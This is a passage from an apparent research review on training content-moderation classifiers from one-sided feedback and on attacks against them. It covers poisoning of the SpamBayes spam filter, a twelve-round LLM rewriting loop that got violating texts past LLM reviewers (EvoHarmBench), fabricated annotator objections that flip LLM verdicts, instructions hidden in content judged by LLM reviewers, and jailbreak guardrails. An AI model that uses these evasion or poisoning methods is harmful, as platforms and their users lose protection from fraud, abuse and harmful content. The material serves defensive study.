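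One-sided feedback can greatly increase the number of mistakes a learner makes. Suppose some rule in a known set labels every input correctly, and a learner that always sees the true label can identify it with at most L mistakes. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* proves that a learner with one-sided feedback can keep its mistakes over T inputs to the order of √(L·T·log T), and that for some sets of rules it can't do better. With L = 10 and a million inputs, this is about 12,000 mistakes, ignoring constant factors, instead of at most 10. According to *Apple Tasting* (2024), L also determines how hard the problem is when no rule fits every label.

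One-sided feedback is even harder to use when the people being classified adapt. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris et al., 2023) studies decisions such as lending and hiring, where applicants can modify what they submit and the decision-maker sees outcomes only for those it accepts. It may therefore learn from the outcomes of people who differ from what their applications suggest.

### Collecting the missing labels

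Large platforms can't have people review everything. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 Facebook figures of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or about four million posts a month per reviewer. Moderation systems therefore often use two thresholds. They remove posts that score above the upper threshold, keep those that score below the lower one, and send the rest to reviewers. If an evasive post scores below the lower threshold, no reviewer sees it, and the classifier never learns from it.

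Lykouris and Weng propose reserving some reviews for posts whose labels would improve later decisions. Their algorithm puts these posts in a separate queue that holds only one post at a time, so that learning doesn't use up the reviewers' capacity. In simulations, it did better than a version that ignored this benefit of labels. Their model allows the mix of posts to vary over time but assumes that the harmfulness of each type of post follows a fixed pattern. An adaptive adversary can break this assumption by moving violations into a type of post that used to be harmless, so an operator has to keep checking types that seem harmless.

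The problem remains when an LLM replaces the classifier. The system studied in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) gets human labels only for the queries it passes to experts, and only after those queries have waited in a queue.

A random audit of accepted inputs covers those the classifier is confident about as well as those it is unsure of, but it finds evasions slowly. In the example, about one accepted input in 1,000 is a violation, so reviewers who check 10,000 will find about ten. Finding 100 would take about 98,000 reviews. Ten examples are few to train on, but an operator could use them to estimate the number of misses at between 470 and 1,800, with 95% confidence.

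Appeals and user reports require less work but give only a minimum number of errors, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026) of Meta argue in the theoretical paper *Accounting for Trust and Safety*. If 2,000 authors in the example appealed successfully, the operator would know that at least 2,000 rejections were wrong, though the true number is 9,900. If confirmed user reports led it to remove 50 accepted inputs, it would know of at least 50 of the 1,000 misses. The minimum holds whoever appeals or reports, as long as reviewers apply the original standard to the original evidence and the reversals belong to the same set of decisions.

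A minimum count of errors can still be enough to show that a system is failing. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a platform that removes a million items, aims for at most 3% of removals to be mistaken and reverses 47,000 of them on appeal. It has missed its target unless more than 36% of those reversals were unjustified. But a low number of successful appeals doesn't show that rejections are safe to use as labels, since many people with a good case may not have appealed. Agarwal and colleagues see no substitute for auditing the decisions that nobody contests. Even an audit will confirm the classifier's errors if the reviewers misread the policy in the same way.

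Sometimes an operator can learn an input's true label only by accepting it. A lender, for instance, can't observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, so it can accept a small random sample of the applications it would normally reject. If the operator in the example did this with 1% of its 18,900 rejections, it would let through 189 inputs, about 90 of them violating. An adversary could also get an unchanged ad through by resubmitting it often enough, as with any filter that decides partly at random. Content platforms rarely need to take this risk, because a reviewer can usually judge a rejected ad without publishing it.

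Whichever of these methods an operator uses, the resulting labels will over-represent some inputs. The standard correction weights each label by the inverse of its propensity score, which is the probability of observing that label. *A recent survey on instance-dependent positive and unlabeled learning* defines the score for positive examples, which here would be violations. Suppose the operator reviews every rejection and a random 1% of accepted inputs. Without weights, violations would make up 31% of the labelled data. If each reviewed accepted input counts 100 times, the share falls back to about 1%. The weights also magnify random variation in the sample. If the audit happened to include 15 evasive inputs instead of ten, the training data would gain the equivalent of 500 extra violations.

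Weighting can't help with inputs that had no chance of review, and it is unreliable when the probability of review is unknown, as with user reports. In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova explain why standard corrections for biased samples often fail under selective labels, even when the data include everything that influenced the decisions. They propose finding cases that experts consistently decide the same way and using that decision in place of the missing label. This is reasonable when the experts judge independently, but a classifier's consistency is no evidence that it is right, because it applies the same rule every time.

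### Resubmission chains as a source of labels

Operators can use resubmission chains to find evasions. When a filter rejects several versions of an ad and then accepts one, the accepted version may be an evasion. There seems to be no published measurement of how well this works, so the following numbers are invented. Suppose 4,000 chains end in acceptance, and 400 of the accepted versions are among the 1,000 evasive inputs in the example. Reviewing all 4,000 accepted versions would uncover 400 evasions, while reviewing 4,000 randomly chosen accepted inputs would uncover about four.

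The review is necessary because labeling every final version as a violation would make 3,600 of the 4,000 labels wrong in this example. That 90% error rate is far worse than the 52% for rejected inputs. In some of those 3,600 chains, the author removed a real violation, and in the others, the first version was already permitted. Telling an honest fix from an evasion can be difficult even for a person, but the chain makes it easier by showing what the author changed and what they kept.

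Once reviewers have labelled a chain, the pairs of versions in it are useful for training. If the rejected and accepted versions both violate the policy, the pair trains the classifier to ignore the disguise that separates them. If an author fixed the violation, the pair isolates the part that broke the rules. In the example of the five ads, adding the fifth version to the training data pushes the classifier to use more than misspellings, which the four rejected versions alone did not do. The operator would still need ordinary inputs in the training data, because a set of only hard cases is also unrepresentative. One operator has tested this problem in production.

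Chains also miss some evasive inputs, such as the 600 in the example that got through without belonging to any known chain. Some were accepted at the first attempt, and others may have come from adversaries who opened a new account after each rejection. An operator who looked only at chains would learn mostly from adversaries who failed at least once and didn't hide it. Random audits can cover the rest. Labels from chains and audits can go into one training set if the operator weights each label by the inverse of the input's chance of being reviewed, so that a final version that reviewers were certain to check counts once and an accepted input from a 1% audit counts 100 times.

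### Poisoning through retraining

The errors described so far can occur without an attack. If a filter retrains on everything it rejects, an adversary can also corrupt it easily, because they only need to submit inputs that the filter will reject.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008), in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, demonstrated an attack on SpamBayes, a popular open-source spam filter. In their scenario, an organisation regularly retrains the filter on all the mail it receives. Attackers send spam padded with many words that are common in legitimate mail, hoping that the retrained filter will block legitimate mail containing those words. The attackers do not control the labels, and the filter correctly learns from every attack message as spam.

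SpamBayes gives each word a score that, before smoothing, is s/(s + h), where s is the share of spam messages that contain the word and h is the share of legitimate messages that do. Suppose the training data contain 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 100 legitimate messages and 10 spam messages. Its score is 0.002/(0.002 + 0.02), or about 0.09, so it counts as a sign of legitimate mail. If 100 attack messages containing the word are then trained on as spam, s rises to 110/5,100 and the score to about 0.52, so the word no longer helps a message get through. The attack raises the scores of thousands of words at once in this way.

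In one training set of 10,000 messages, 101 attack messages made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The attack messages were so long that when they made up 2% of the training set, they contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail. An operator who checked message lengths could have noticed them.

A narrower attack was meant to block one particular email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. Nelson and colleagues added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attackers could guess 30% of the words in each target email, the filter changed its classification of 60% of the 20 targets.

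Human labelling doesn't prevent either attack, since a careful reviewer would also label the messages as spam. A spammer can also do the same damage without intending to poison the filter, by adding innocent words only to get past the current version.

Nelson and colleagues tested a defence that measures the effect of each message before training on it. The defender trains a small filter with and without the message and compares the two filters' errors on a separate set of 50 messages, repeating this with five random samples. The test identified every message from the broad attack and flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It couldn't detect the narrower attack, because that attack affected a future email that wasn't in the test data.

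This defence might also discard evasive examples that the classifier needs. A violating ad made up mostly of honest material could by itself raise the false positive rate, so the test would remove it. The remedy from Evans's malware experiment is to add harmless files that contain the same material, which keeps the example and counteracts the false positives it causes.

Another defence reset the filter's thresholds after each training run, because the attack was expected to raise the scores of both spam and legitimate mail. SpamBayes sorts mail into spam, legitimate and unsure. With the new thresholds, it never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data.

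User reports give adversaries some control over the labels too. Sculley and Cormack found that user feedback, which can be mistaken, inconsistent or deliberately false, could harm or even break the best spam filters of the time. Their modified filters coped with errors spread evenly over all messages but still struggled with the errors people really make, probably because those errors cluster. If users mislabel 5% of every kind of message at random, most labels for each kind are still correct, but the same number of false labels concentrated on one newsletter can outnumber its correct ones. A group that coordinates false reports against a competitor would produce such a cluster, so an operator should have a reviewer confirm reports before using them as labels.

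Operators can also consider where training data come from. For web text used to train language models, *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) suggests giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and treating a page as riskier if new user-submitted text appears between two snapshots. A filter's operator could similarly give less weight to rejections from new accounts and limit how many training examples each account can supply.

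An attacker who can alter stored training data can do much more damage. In *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, Ariffin, Haris and colleagues (2026) studied a detector that sorts network connections into harmless traffic and seven kinds of attack. It learns these eight classes two at a time. To avoid forgetting earlier classes, it stores some old examples and mixes them into each new round of training. With a store of 1% of the training connections, the detector classified more than 99% of test connections correctly. When the attacker gave every stored example a wrong label, accuracy fell to 0.5%.

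The 1% is the size of the store, and the attack corrupted all of it, so the experiment does not show that a few wrong labels can ruin a classifier. A detector with no store also scored 0.5%. In this setup, harmless traffic appears only in the first stage, and a detector that forgets earlier stages assigns almost everything to the last two classes it learned, which make up 0.5% of the test data. When harmless traffic appeared in every stage, as it would for a working filter, a detector with no store still classified 77% of connections correctly. Ariffin and colleagues tested the attack only in the setup with harmless traffic confined to the first stage, so the collapse might be much less severe in practice.

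They also tested a less noticeable attack, in which the attacker gave some stored examples an unusual timing pattern and labelled them harmless. Overall accuracy stayed above 97%, but in the six cases where the estimate was valid, at least 95% of malicious connections with that pattern passed as harmless. In three other cases the estimate was above 100%, which is impossible. All the experiments used one dataset and one random seed.

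Ariffin and colleagues recommend protecting stored examples from tampering and periodically rechecking their features and labels. Many operators would also test a retrained classifier on a fixed set of trusted examples before deploying it. This test would catch the attack that flipped every label, but it would miss the hidden timing pattern unless the trusted examples included it.

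## How well do LLM-based reviewers hold up when authors rewrite after each rejection?

The classifiers described so far learned what to reject from labelled examples. An LLM-based reviewer is a large language model that checks content against a written policy, which the operator includes in the prompt, the text sent to the model with each request. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that returns a label with an explanation. Anyone can download the model, so an adversary who knows or can guess the policy could practise evading it on a private copy, where the operator can't see the attempts.

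### Judging from a written policy

Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) of Spotify compare older classifiers with LLM-based reviewers in *Policy-as-Prompt*. An older classifier learns a policy only from the labels that annotators give its training examples. If the policy changes, some of the old labels become wrong, and relabelling them all is often impractical. With an LLM-based reviewer, the operator edits the policy and the next decision uses the new version, so adding one sentence can ban a new product on the day it appears.

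The drawback is that every decision depends on the wording of the prompt. In a large labelled dataset, correct labels can outweigh a few mistaken ones, but a prompt has no such redundancy. According to Palla and colleagues, changing paragraphs to bullet points or altering the punctuation can significantly change a model's output. *Case as Judge* (2026) similarly says that a minor wording change in a policy update can alter decisions on content that hasn't changed. An operator who adds a sentence to stop one kind of evasion may therefore start accepting something the old prompt rejected, and can find out only by testing the new prompt on a wide range of examples.

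An LLM-based reviewer may also follow instructions in the text it judges. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose input combines an instruction, the policy and the content. The model estimates the probability of a violation from all three, and the author writes the content. In a traditional spam filter, a word can affect the score only through the weight it got in training, but an LLM responds to instructions, so content that resembles an instruction can change how it applies the policy. Developers try to prevent this by giving the operator's instructions priority over other text, but Neumann and colleagues argue that such instructions are too unreliable to guarantee the system's behavior.

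### When the author has an LLM too

Lowd and Meek's searches needed thousands of queries and worked on lists of words rather than whole sentences. An LLM removes much of this difficulty because it can produce any number of fluent rewrites and use a rejection to decide what to change next. The author therefore doesn't need to know which features the reviewer relies on.

In Dalvi and colleagues' spam game, the labour and other drawbacks of each change limit how far the spammer will go. Automated rewriting removes most of the labour. It also helps honest authors, as with the model Tencent trained to fix rejected ads, so an operator can't treat a long series of fluent revisions as a sign of bad intent.

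### Twelve tries at a 5% miss rate

Operators usually measure errors per submission, but an adversary needs only one accepted version. Suppose a reviewer misses 5% of violating submissions, and an adversary submits up to twelve versions of an ad. If the errors are independent across versions, the chance that the reviewer rejects all twelve is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the adversary has a 46% chance of getting at least one through.

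If the reviewer has a miss rate of p, an adversary who makes t independent tries has a 1 − (1 − p)^t chance of at least one acceptance. Over twelve tries, that chance is 11% if the miss rate is 1% and 72% if it is 10%. To keep it to 5%, the operator would need a miss rate of about 0.43%.

A reviewer's errors on successive versions of one ad are unlikely to be independent, because the versions have a lot in common. Suppose the reviewer always catches half of all violating ads, however they are reworded, and misses each version of the other half 10% of the time. The miss rate per submission is still 5%, but the average chance that a violating ad gets through within twelve tries falls to 36%. In the extreme case, the reviewer misses every version of 5% of violating ads and catches every version of the rest, so the chance stays at 5% however many times the ads are rewritten.

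Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to false positives in *FLAME*, a system for moderating chatbots. With a false positive rate of 1% per message, the formula gives a 4.9% chance of at least one wrongful block in a five-message chat. After deployment, the share of chats with a reported wrongful block was only about 1.8 times the rate per message. Bakulin and colleagues attribute the gap to users mostly keeping to safe topics. Some users may also not have reported wrongful blocks.

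Adaptation has the opposite effect, because an author who learns from rejections has a better chance with each new version. If the chance of acceptance starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points after every rejection, the author has an 88% chance of being accepted within twelve tries. We can't tell from the formula alone whether correlation or adaptation matters more for a real reviewer.

### Twelve rounds of rewriting in EvoHarmBench

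Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), a team at Alibaba, measured the effect of adaptation in *EvoHarmBench*. They collected 5,002 violating texts that had escaped moderation on Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The texts cover five categories in roughly equal numbers: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that diverts users to other sites or contacts. Two professional moderators assessed each text and a third checked the result. The team then grouped texts with similar intent and disguises into 229 clusters of 5 to 25.

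The attack develops one rewriting strategy for each cluster over twelve rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. An LLM rewrites every text in the cluster according to the current strategy.
2. The reviewer accepts or rejects each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. An LLM compares each rewrite with the original and scores how recognisable the harmful intent still is.
4. An LLM uses the decisions, reasons and scores to propose a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it does better on the same texts.

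An attack on a text succeeds if the reviewer accepts the rewrite and the intent score is at least 0.5 out of 1. Without the minimum intent score, an attack could succeed by removing whatever broke the rules.

Jian and colleagues tested thirteen reviewers, seven of them leading general-purpose LLMs. They also submitted the original texts to these seven, with the same reviewer instructions. The table shows how often violating content got through.

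| Reviewer | Original texts | After twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

The 80.3% average is the share of texts that got through when rewritten with the final strategy, not the chance of at least one success in twelve tries. Adaptation therefore roughly doubled the miss rate for a single submission, and an adversary who had found a good strategy could reuse it on similar content.

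Finding that strategy took about 260 submissions, because each of the twelve rounds tested it on the whole cluster, and clusters averaged 22 texts. This is far fewer than the 9,000 or more in Lowd and Meek's experiments, but an adversary with one account and a limit of ten submissions a day would still need almost a month. The attacker also received the reviewer's reasons, which many platforms withhold.

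Attack success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so allowing fewer rounds would prevent less of the damage than one might expect. The plateau is consistent with some content being hard to disguise from a given reviewer, however often the author rewrites it. Average success was 91.7% for pornography and 89.8% for gambling and fraud, but 62.5% for abuse. GPT-5.5 let through 97.7% of the gambling and fraud texts and 46.8% of the abusive ones. An operator who cares mainly about one policy would learn little from the overall average.

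### How far to trust the 80.3%

The same model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, rewrote the texts, improved the strategies and judged whether the harmful intent had survived. To check these judgements, Jian and colleagues had people examine 438 rewrites that the reviewers had accepted. The model had labelled 272 of them still harmful, and people agreed on 228 (84%). It had labelled the other 166 no longer harmful, but people considered 128 of those harmful.

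Jian and colleagues conclude that their success rates are lower bounds, but this doesn't follow for the seven leading LLMs. If the same proportions hold for them, people would confirm 84% of the successes behind the 80.3% rate, or about 67% of all texts. The rewrites that the judge wrongly discarded could add at most 15 percentage points, even if the reviewers had accepted every remaining text. By human judgement, the true rate would then be between about 67% and 83%, which is still far above 38.4%.

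The result also depends on the attacker's model. When Jian and colleagues kept Gemini 3.1 Pro as the reviewer and used Qwen3-32B for the attacker's tasks, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 39.9%, hardly more than the 37.1% for unchanged texts. With GPT-5.5 as the attacker, the rate was 12.3%, mostly because GPT-5.5 refused, wrote compliant versions or returned warnings. Scoring may explain part of the difference, since the attacker's model also judged whether the rewrite kept the original intent. But the refusals show that safeguards in the rewriting model can protect a platform that doesn't control that model, as long as adversaries can't easily switch to one that refuses less.

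Some rewrites developed against one reviewer also worked on others. For each of GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, Jian and colleagues submitted 1,000 final rewrites aimed at that model to the other two. Between 49% and 55% succeeded, roughly 14 to 21 points above the second reviewer's miss rate on the unchanged texts. A platform that required both reviewers to accept a text would therefore let through at most about half of these rewrites. This would be an improvement, but an adversary could then adapt to the pair.

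The starting texts were harder to detect than ordinary violations because each had already escaped moderation, so the 38.4% does not estimate how often these models miss violations in general. All the texts came from Chinese platforms, and Jian and colleagues caution that the patterns may not apply directly to other languages.

EvoHarmBench also contains no permitted content, so it can't measure false positives. A reviewer that rejected everything would have an attack success rate of zero. A reviewer's strictness can depend on its instructions. In the advertising category, for example, reviewers were instructed to accept a text when the evidence was insufficient, to avoid harming ordinary users. Stricter instructions might have stopped more attacks, but the benchmark can't measure how many permitted texts they would have blocked. Since the reviewers had the same instructions with and without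 rewriting, leniency alone can't explain the gap between 38.4% and 80.3%.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data

The other six reviewers were three small open models, each tested before and after fine-tuning (further training on examples of a specific task). The training data were 5,000 expert-labelled posts from a real moderation platform, half of them harmful, in the same five categories. Jian and colleagues ran the full attack from scratch against each version.

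| Model | Attack success before fine-tuning | Attack success after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 92.2% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 90.6% | 92.5% |

When attacks were repeated on a smaller set of 20 clusters, their success rate had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, so the change for Qwen3-8B is too small to be meaningful. Success rates in some categories changed much more than the overall rates. Attack success fell from 98.6% to 79.0% for pornographic content on Qwen3-4B and rose from 72.3% to 84.4% for spam on DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

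Correctly labelled examples of real violations thus gave almost no overall protection against an adversary who could keep rewriting. Similarly, monthly updates on ordinary new apps left the malware detectors open to evasion. In both cases, the training data did not come from the attack the model would face. The EvoHarmBench experiment therefore does not show whether training on the successful rewrites would have worked better.

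### Objecting to a correct verdict

An author can also try to overturn the reviewer's verdict without changing the content. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a related weakness in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*. Many moderation systems let human reviewers comment on a model's verdict before the model makes it final. Lu and colleagues asked LLMs whether posts were hateful, then showed each model a fabricated objection from a supposedly trained annotator who disagreed. The simplest objections only stated the opposite label. Others added a different rule for what counts as hateful, a reason specific to the post, or both.

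Each cell in the table gives the share of English social media posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus that the model classified correctly before and after an objection arguing for the wrong label. The objections included both a rule and a reason.

| Model | Hateful posts | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.7% → 56.1% | 90.1% → 70.6% |
| Gemini-2.5 | 89.3% → 64.2% | 80.2% → 38.9% |
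| Claude-4.5 | 82.5% → 34.1% | 88.7% → 41.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.2% → 38.1% | 66.6% → 6.4% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 65.0% → 59.8% | 91.5% → 30.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.1% → 0.8% | 70.9% → 7.5% |

The errors in the first column of results help someone who wants to keep a hateful post online, while those in the second help someone who wants an opponent's harmless post removed. The models differed greatly in which error they were more likely to make. After an objection, Gemma4-E4B caught almost as many hateful posts as before but rejected about 70% of the harmless ones. A model's accuracy without an objection poorly predicted how well it would resist one. Claude-4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the six models, but its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 37.6% after an objection, while GPT-5.1's fell only from 83.9% to 63.4%.

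A second objection of a different kind lowered accuracy further. When Lu and colleagues instead followed the first objection with a neutral request to reconsider, the models did not return to their original verdicts, and GPT-5.1's accuracy fell further. So asking a model to check its answer does not reliably undo the effect of a misleading comment.

An operator who solves the problem by ignoring all comments also loses useful ones. When Lu and colleagues used objections that supported the correct label, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 97.3%. The model moved towards whichever label the annotator supported, which helps if the annotator is right.

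Telling Qwen3-8B to set aside the annotator's opinion raised its accuracy after a false objection from 22.3% to 44.3%, still well below the original 75.9%. Showing it a correct annotator's comment before the false one raised accuracy to 53.7%, but only because the model then called nearly everything hateful, classifying 99.8% of hateful posts correctly but only 7.6% of harmless ones.

Fine-tuning worked much better. After training on data that included objections of this style, Qwen3-8B classified 84.6% of posts correctly despite a false objection, compared with 87.6% without one. Llama-3.1-8B reached 86.2% despite a false objection, up from about 4% before fine-tuning. These gains are far larger than those in EvoHarmBench, but the training data resembled the attack, and nobody searched for new kinds of objections that might fool the fine-tuned models. Lu and colleagues tested only false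 objections, so a model could do well by ignoring every objection, even correct ones.

In these experiments, the false message came through a channel meant for trusted reviewers, which an ordinary author normally couldn't use. The results would be more relevant to resubmission if a platform gave an author's written appeal to the same model that rejected the content. They suggest such a platform should at least clearly label the appeal as the author's and have someone check any facts it relies on. Lu and colleagues did not test whether models resist objections better when those objections are labeled as the author's.

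### Research papers revised for an AI reviewer

Researchers also revise and resubmit rejected papers, and some conferences have begun to use LLMs to write reviews. A weak paper breaks no rule, but an LLM reviewer has a similar problem because it must tell whether a revision improved the research or only its presentation.

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested how presentation affects AI reviewers, using papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. They gave an LLM each paper with an AI-written review and had it rewrite the paper, with no human checking the result. The rewrite was meant to be only cosmetic, but it raised the AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points. The gain is modest, since the same reviewers' average scores for the original papers were about 6.1 and 7.3. But the method took only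 one attempt and required no knowledge of how the reviewers worked. It also broke no conference rule, because authors may use AI to improve their writing, whereas conferences forbid hidden instructions to AI reviewers and reject papers that contain them.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated resubmission in *LLM-REVal*. They took 100 papers by human authors and had an LLM write others on the same topics. An AI reviewer accepted papers with an average score of at least 6 out of 10. Another LLM then used the reviews to revise the rejected papers and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds. Scores rose substantially after revision. Human judges also found that the papers had improved, so the higher scores didn't come only from exploiting the reviewer.

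In the simulation, the AI reviewer also kept giving low scores to some human-written papers even after revision, particularly ones that discussed risks or fairness, although human judges considered them valuable. These errors are correlated across attempts, so the formula for independent tries would greatly overstate such papers' chances of acceptance.

The reviewer also favoured LLM-written papers, which beat human-written papers on the same topic in 66% of comparisons and lost in 26%. Human judges did not share this preference. To save time, Li and colleagues had let the LLM predict its experimental results instead of running the experiments, so the reviewer was giving higher scores to papers whose findings had no experiments behind them.

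*AppliedScientist* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly revised rejected papers in response to an AI reviewer that had no memory of earlier versions. The system resolved 128 of 150 weaknesses in how the research was carried out, such as problems with experiments, but only 2 of 18 weaknesses in the underlying idea. A second AI reviewer, which had not guided the revisions, also gave later versions higher scores.

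That second opinion is useful but not fully independent. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with one another and only 0.15 with human scores, so two AI reviewers may give higher scores for the same superficial changes. An operator who adds a second reviewer to catch violations has the same problem. If two reviewers each miss 5% of violating ads and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of violating ads get past both. If their errors have a correlation of 0.49, about 2.6% do. The correlation between errors may differ from the correlation between scores, but the calculation shows how much shared weaknesses can reduce the benefit of a second reviewer.

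### Disguised advertisements

Advertising is closer to the problem of prohibited content, but published tests tend to use fixed sets of disguised ads. *ARGUS* (2026) describes an ad-review system trained through a three-party adversarial game and tests it on 2,000 disguised examples. The share of violations caught by an ordinary fine-tuned model fell from 71.1% to 44.0% on the disguised ads. ARGUS caught an average of 78.3%, a relative drop of 6.2%.

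This shows that training can make a reviewer much less easily fooled by known disguises, but ARGUS still missed about 22% of the disguised ads. If those errors were independent across versions, an advertiser would have a 52% chance of getting at least one of three versions accepted. The real figure could be lower if errors are correlated or higher if advertisers adapt, and a fixed test can't show which.

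*RAVEN* (2025) describes a deployed system for reviewing video ads in which a model makes the first decision and human reviewers decide appeals. The reviewers also check random samples of published ads to find violations that the model missed and to spot new kinds of violation early.

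## Can retraining keep up with new evasions of LLM-based classifiers?

Fine-tuning on ordinary moderation data gave the models in EvoHarmBench almost no protection, so an operator may do better to train on evasions as they appear. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed a quick way to do this for guardrails that screen requests to an LLM for jailbreaks. Jailbreaks are inputs designed to make an LLM produce harmful content that its developers trained it to refuse. Attackers had publicly broken some of the best defences within hours of release. Peng and colleagues suggested that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each kind after seeing a few examples, rather than count on a guardrail nobody can evade.

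The method can start from a single observed jailbreak. A language model summarises how the jailbreak works, then writes up to 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful aims. The operator fine-tunes the guardrail on these attacks together with ordinary user requests, then sets the threshold to keep the overall refusal rate unchanged.

Peng and colleagues tested this with six published attack strategies and three LLMs protected by the same guardrail model. After the guardrail learned from one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell more than 240-fold for new attacks using those strategies, and more than 15-fold for variants missing from the training data. The generated attacks accounted for much of the gain. Across both kinds of test, attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when the guardrail trained only on repeated copies of the observed examples, and 1.3% when it trained on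 the full generated set.

In a simpler defence, a language model wrote text patterns for a filter to block. This filter also cut attack success more than 15-fold on the strategies it had seen, but it lost more of its effect on unseen variants than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning barely raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, but the training and test requests came from the same collection, which probably made the increase smaller than it would be on other requests.

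Peng and colleagues chose the modifications used in the unseen variants themselves, and no attacker searched for a way past the retrained guardrail. They warn that adversaries who know how an operator responds might design attacks around that response. The method also assumes that the operator can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards.

### Four later systems

Later systems differ in how they find their failures, what they change in response and who attacks them afterwards. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a small guardrail that updates itself when it receives an unusual input. *RvB* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated adversary to attack a guardrail, which responds by extending its written rules. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also simulates the adversary but retrains the guardrail itself.

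The fourth system, SESG, has been in production since April 2026 at Sangfor, a Chinese security vendor. Its developers, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), describe it in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*.

| System | What triggers an update | What changes | Tests after updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptiveGuard, by Yang and colleagues | An input unlike the training data | A small set of added parameters | Further examples of the same attack |
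| RvB, by Huang and colleagues | A simulated adversary's successes | Written rules | New attacks on each updated guardrail, and fixed benchmarks |
| DARWIN, by Qi and colleagues | A simulated adversary that keeps developing | The whole model, starting from its last version | New attacks, and a fixed set of unfamiliar ones |
| SESG, by Ming and colleagues | Reports or unfamiliar traffic, confirmed by a person | The whole model, starting from the base model | Fixed sets of real and reproduced attacks |

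### Finding the failures

AdaptiveGuard represents each input as a list of numbers and measures its distance from the average safe and the average unsafe training example. If the input is farther from both than 99% of the training data, the system treats it as unfamiliar and updates on it. Yang and colleagues tested the detector on 1,050 jailbreaks made with ten known methods and 954 ordinary prompts. It flagged 95.5% of the jailbreaks as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of the inputs it flagged were jailbreaks.

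The second figure depends on jailbreaks making up half of the test. It implies that the detector flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. If a service received 1,000 such jailbreaks in a million inputs, the detector would flag about 955 of them along with about 35,000 ordinary inputs, so an operator could not safely treat every flagged input as an attack.

A more basic weakness of detectors that look for unusual form is that they can miss new harms written in ordinary language. Ming and colleagues ran AdaptiveGuard on six threats that had got past Sangfor's guardrail. Three were familiar harms in new disguises, and three were kinds of harm the guardrail had never learned to reject: false claims about which country a territory belongs to, misinformation that could lead to physical injury, and help with gambling. AdaptiveGuard's detector flagged nothing for the two kinds of misinformation,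 so the guardrail never updated. Its F1 scores on them were 18.8 and 70.1, while SESG reached about 99 on both.

F1, the score used earlier for malware detectors, combines recall, the share of harmful inputs caught, with precision, the share of rejections that are correct. It equals 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), usually multiplied by 100, and is high only if both precision and recall are high. A guardrail that caught 10% of harmful inputs and made no false rejections would score about 18.

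On the other four threats, the detector flagged between 20% and 60% of the examples. Ming and colleagues still gave AdaptiveGuard all of SESG's generated training data for those threats, but it scored below SESG on each. The comparison favours SESG because SESG's developers ran the test on threats from their own traffic. But the failure to flag misinformation follows from AdaptiveGuard's design, and would probably appear in a neutral test too.

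SESG relies more on people. Sangfor's security staff collect new disguises from customers, internal exercises and published research. Customers are also the main source of reports about new kinds of harm. A bank, for example, might notice that the guardrail lets through requests for help with gambling.

To supplement these reports, an automatic search measures each conversation's average distance in meaning from its ten nearest neighbours in the training data and keeps the most distant conversations. Once at least 30 of these form a cluster, a person decides whether they represent a new harm, a harmless change in traffic, or noise.

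People confirm every trigger, which takes about two hours, including preparing the evidence. Ming and colleagues keep this step because it makes the system harder to poison.

RvB and DARWIN use simulated adversaries, so they can find failures before deployment and without customer reports. Like any proactive retraining, they can expose only the weaknesses that the simulation reaches.

### Training on more than the evasions

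Once someone confirms a threat, SESG uses several language models to turn at least 30 examples into about 4,000, half of them harmful and half harmless. For a new disguise, it applies the disguise to both harmful and harmless requests, so that the guardrail doesn't learn to flag requests just for using the disguise. For a new kind of harm, it writes harmless requests on the same topic. The gambling set, for example, includes harmful requests for betting advice and harmless ones about regulation or discouraging gambling.

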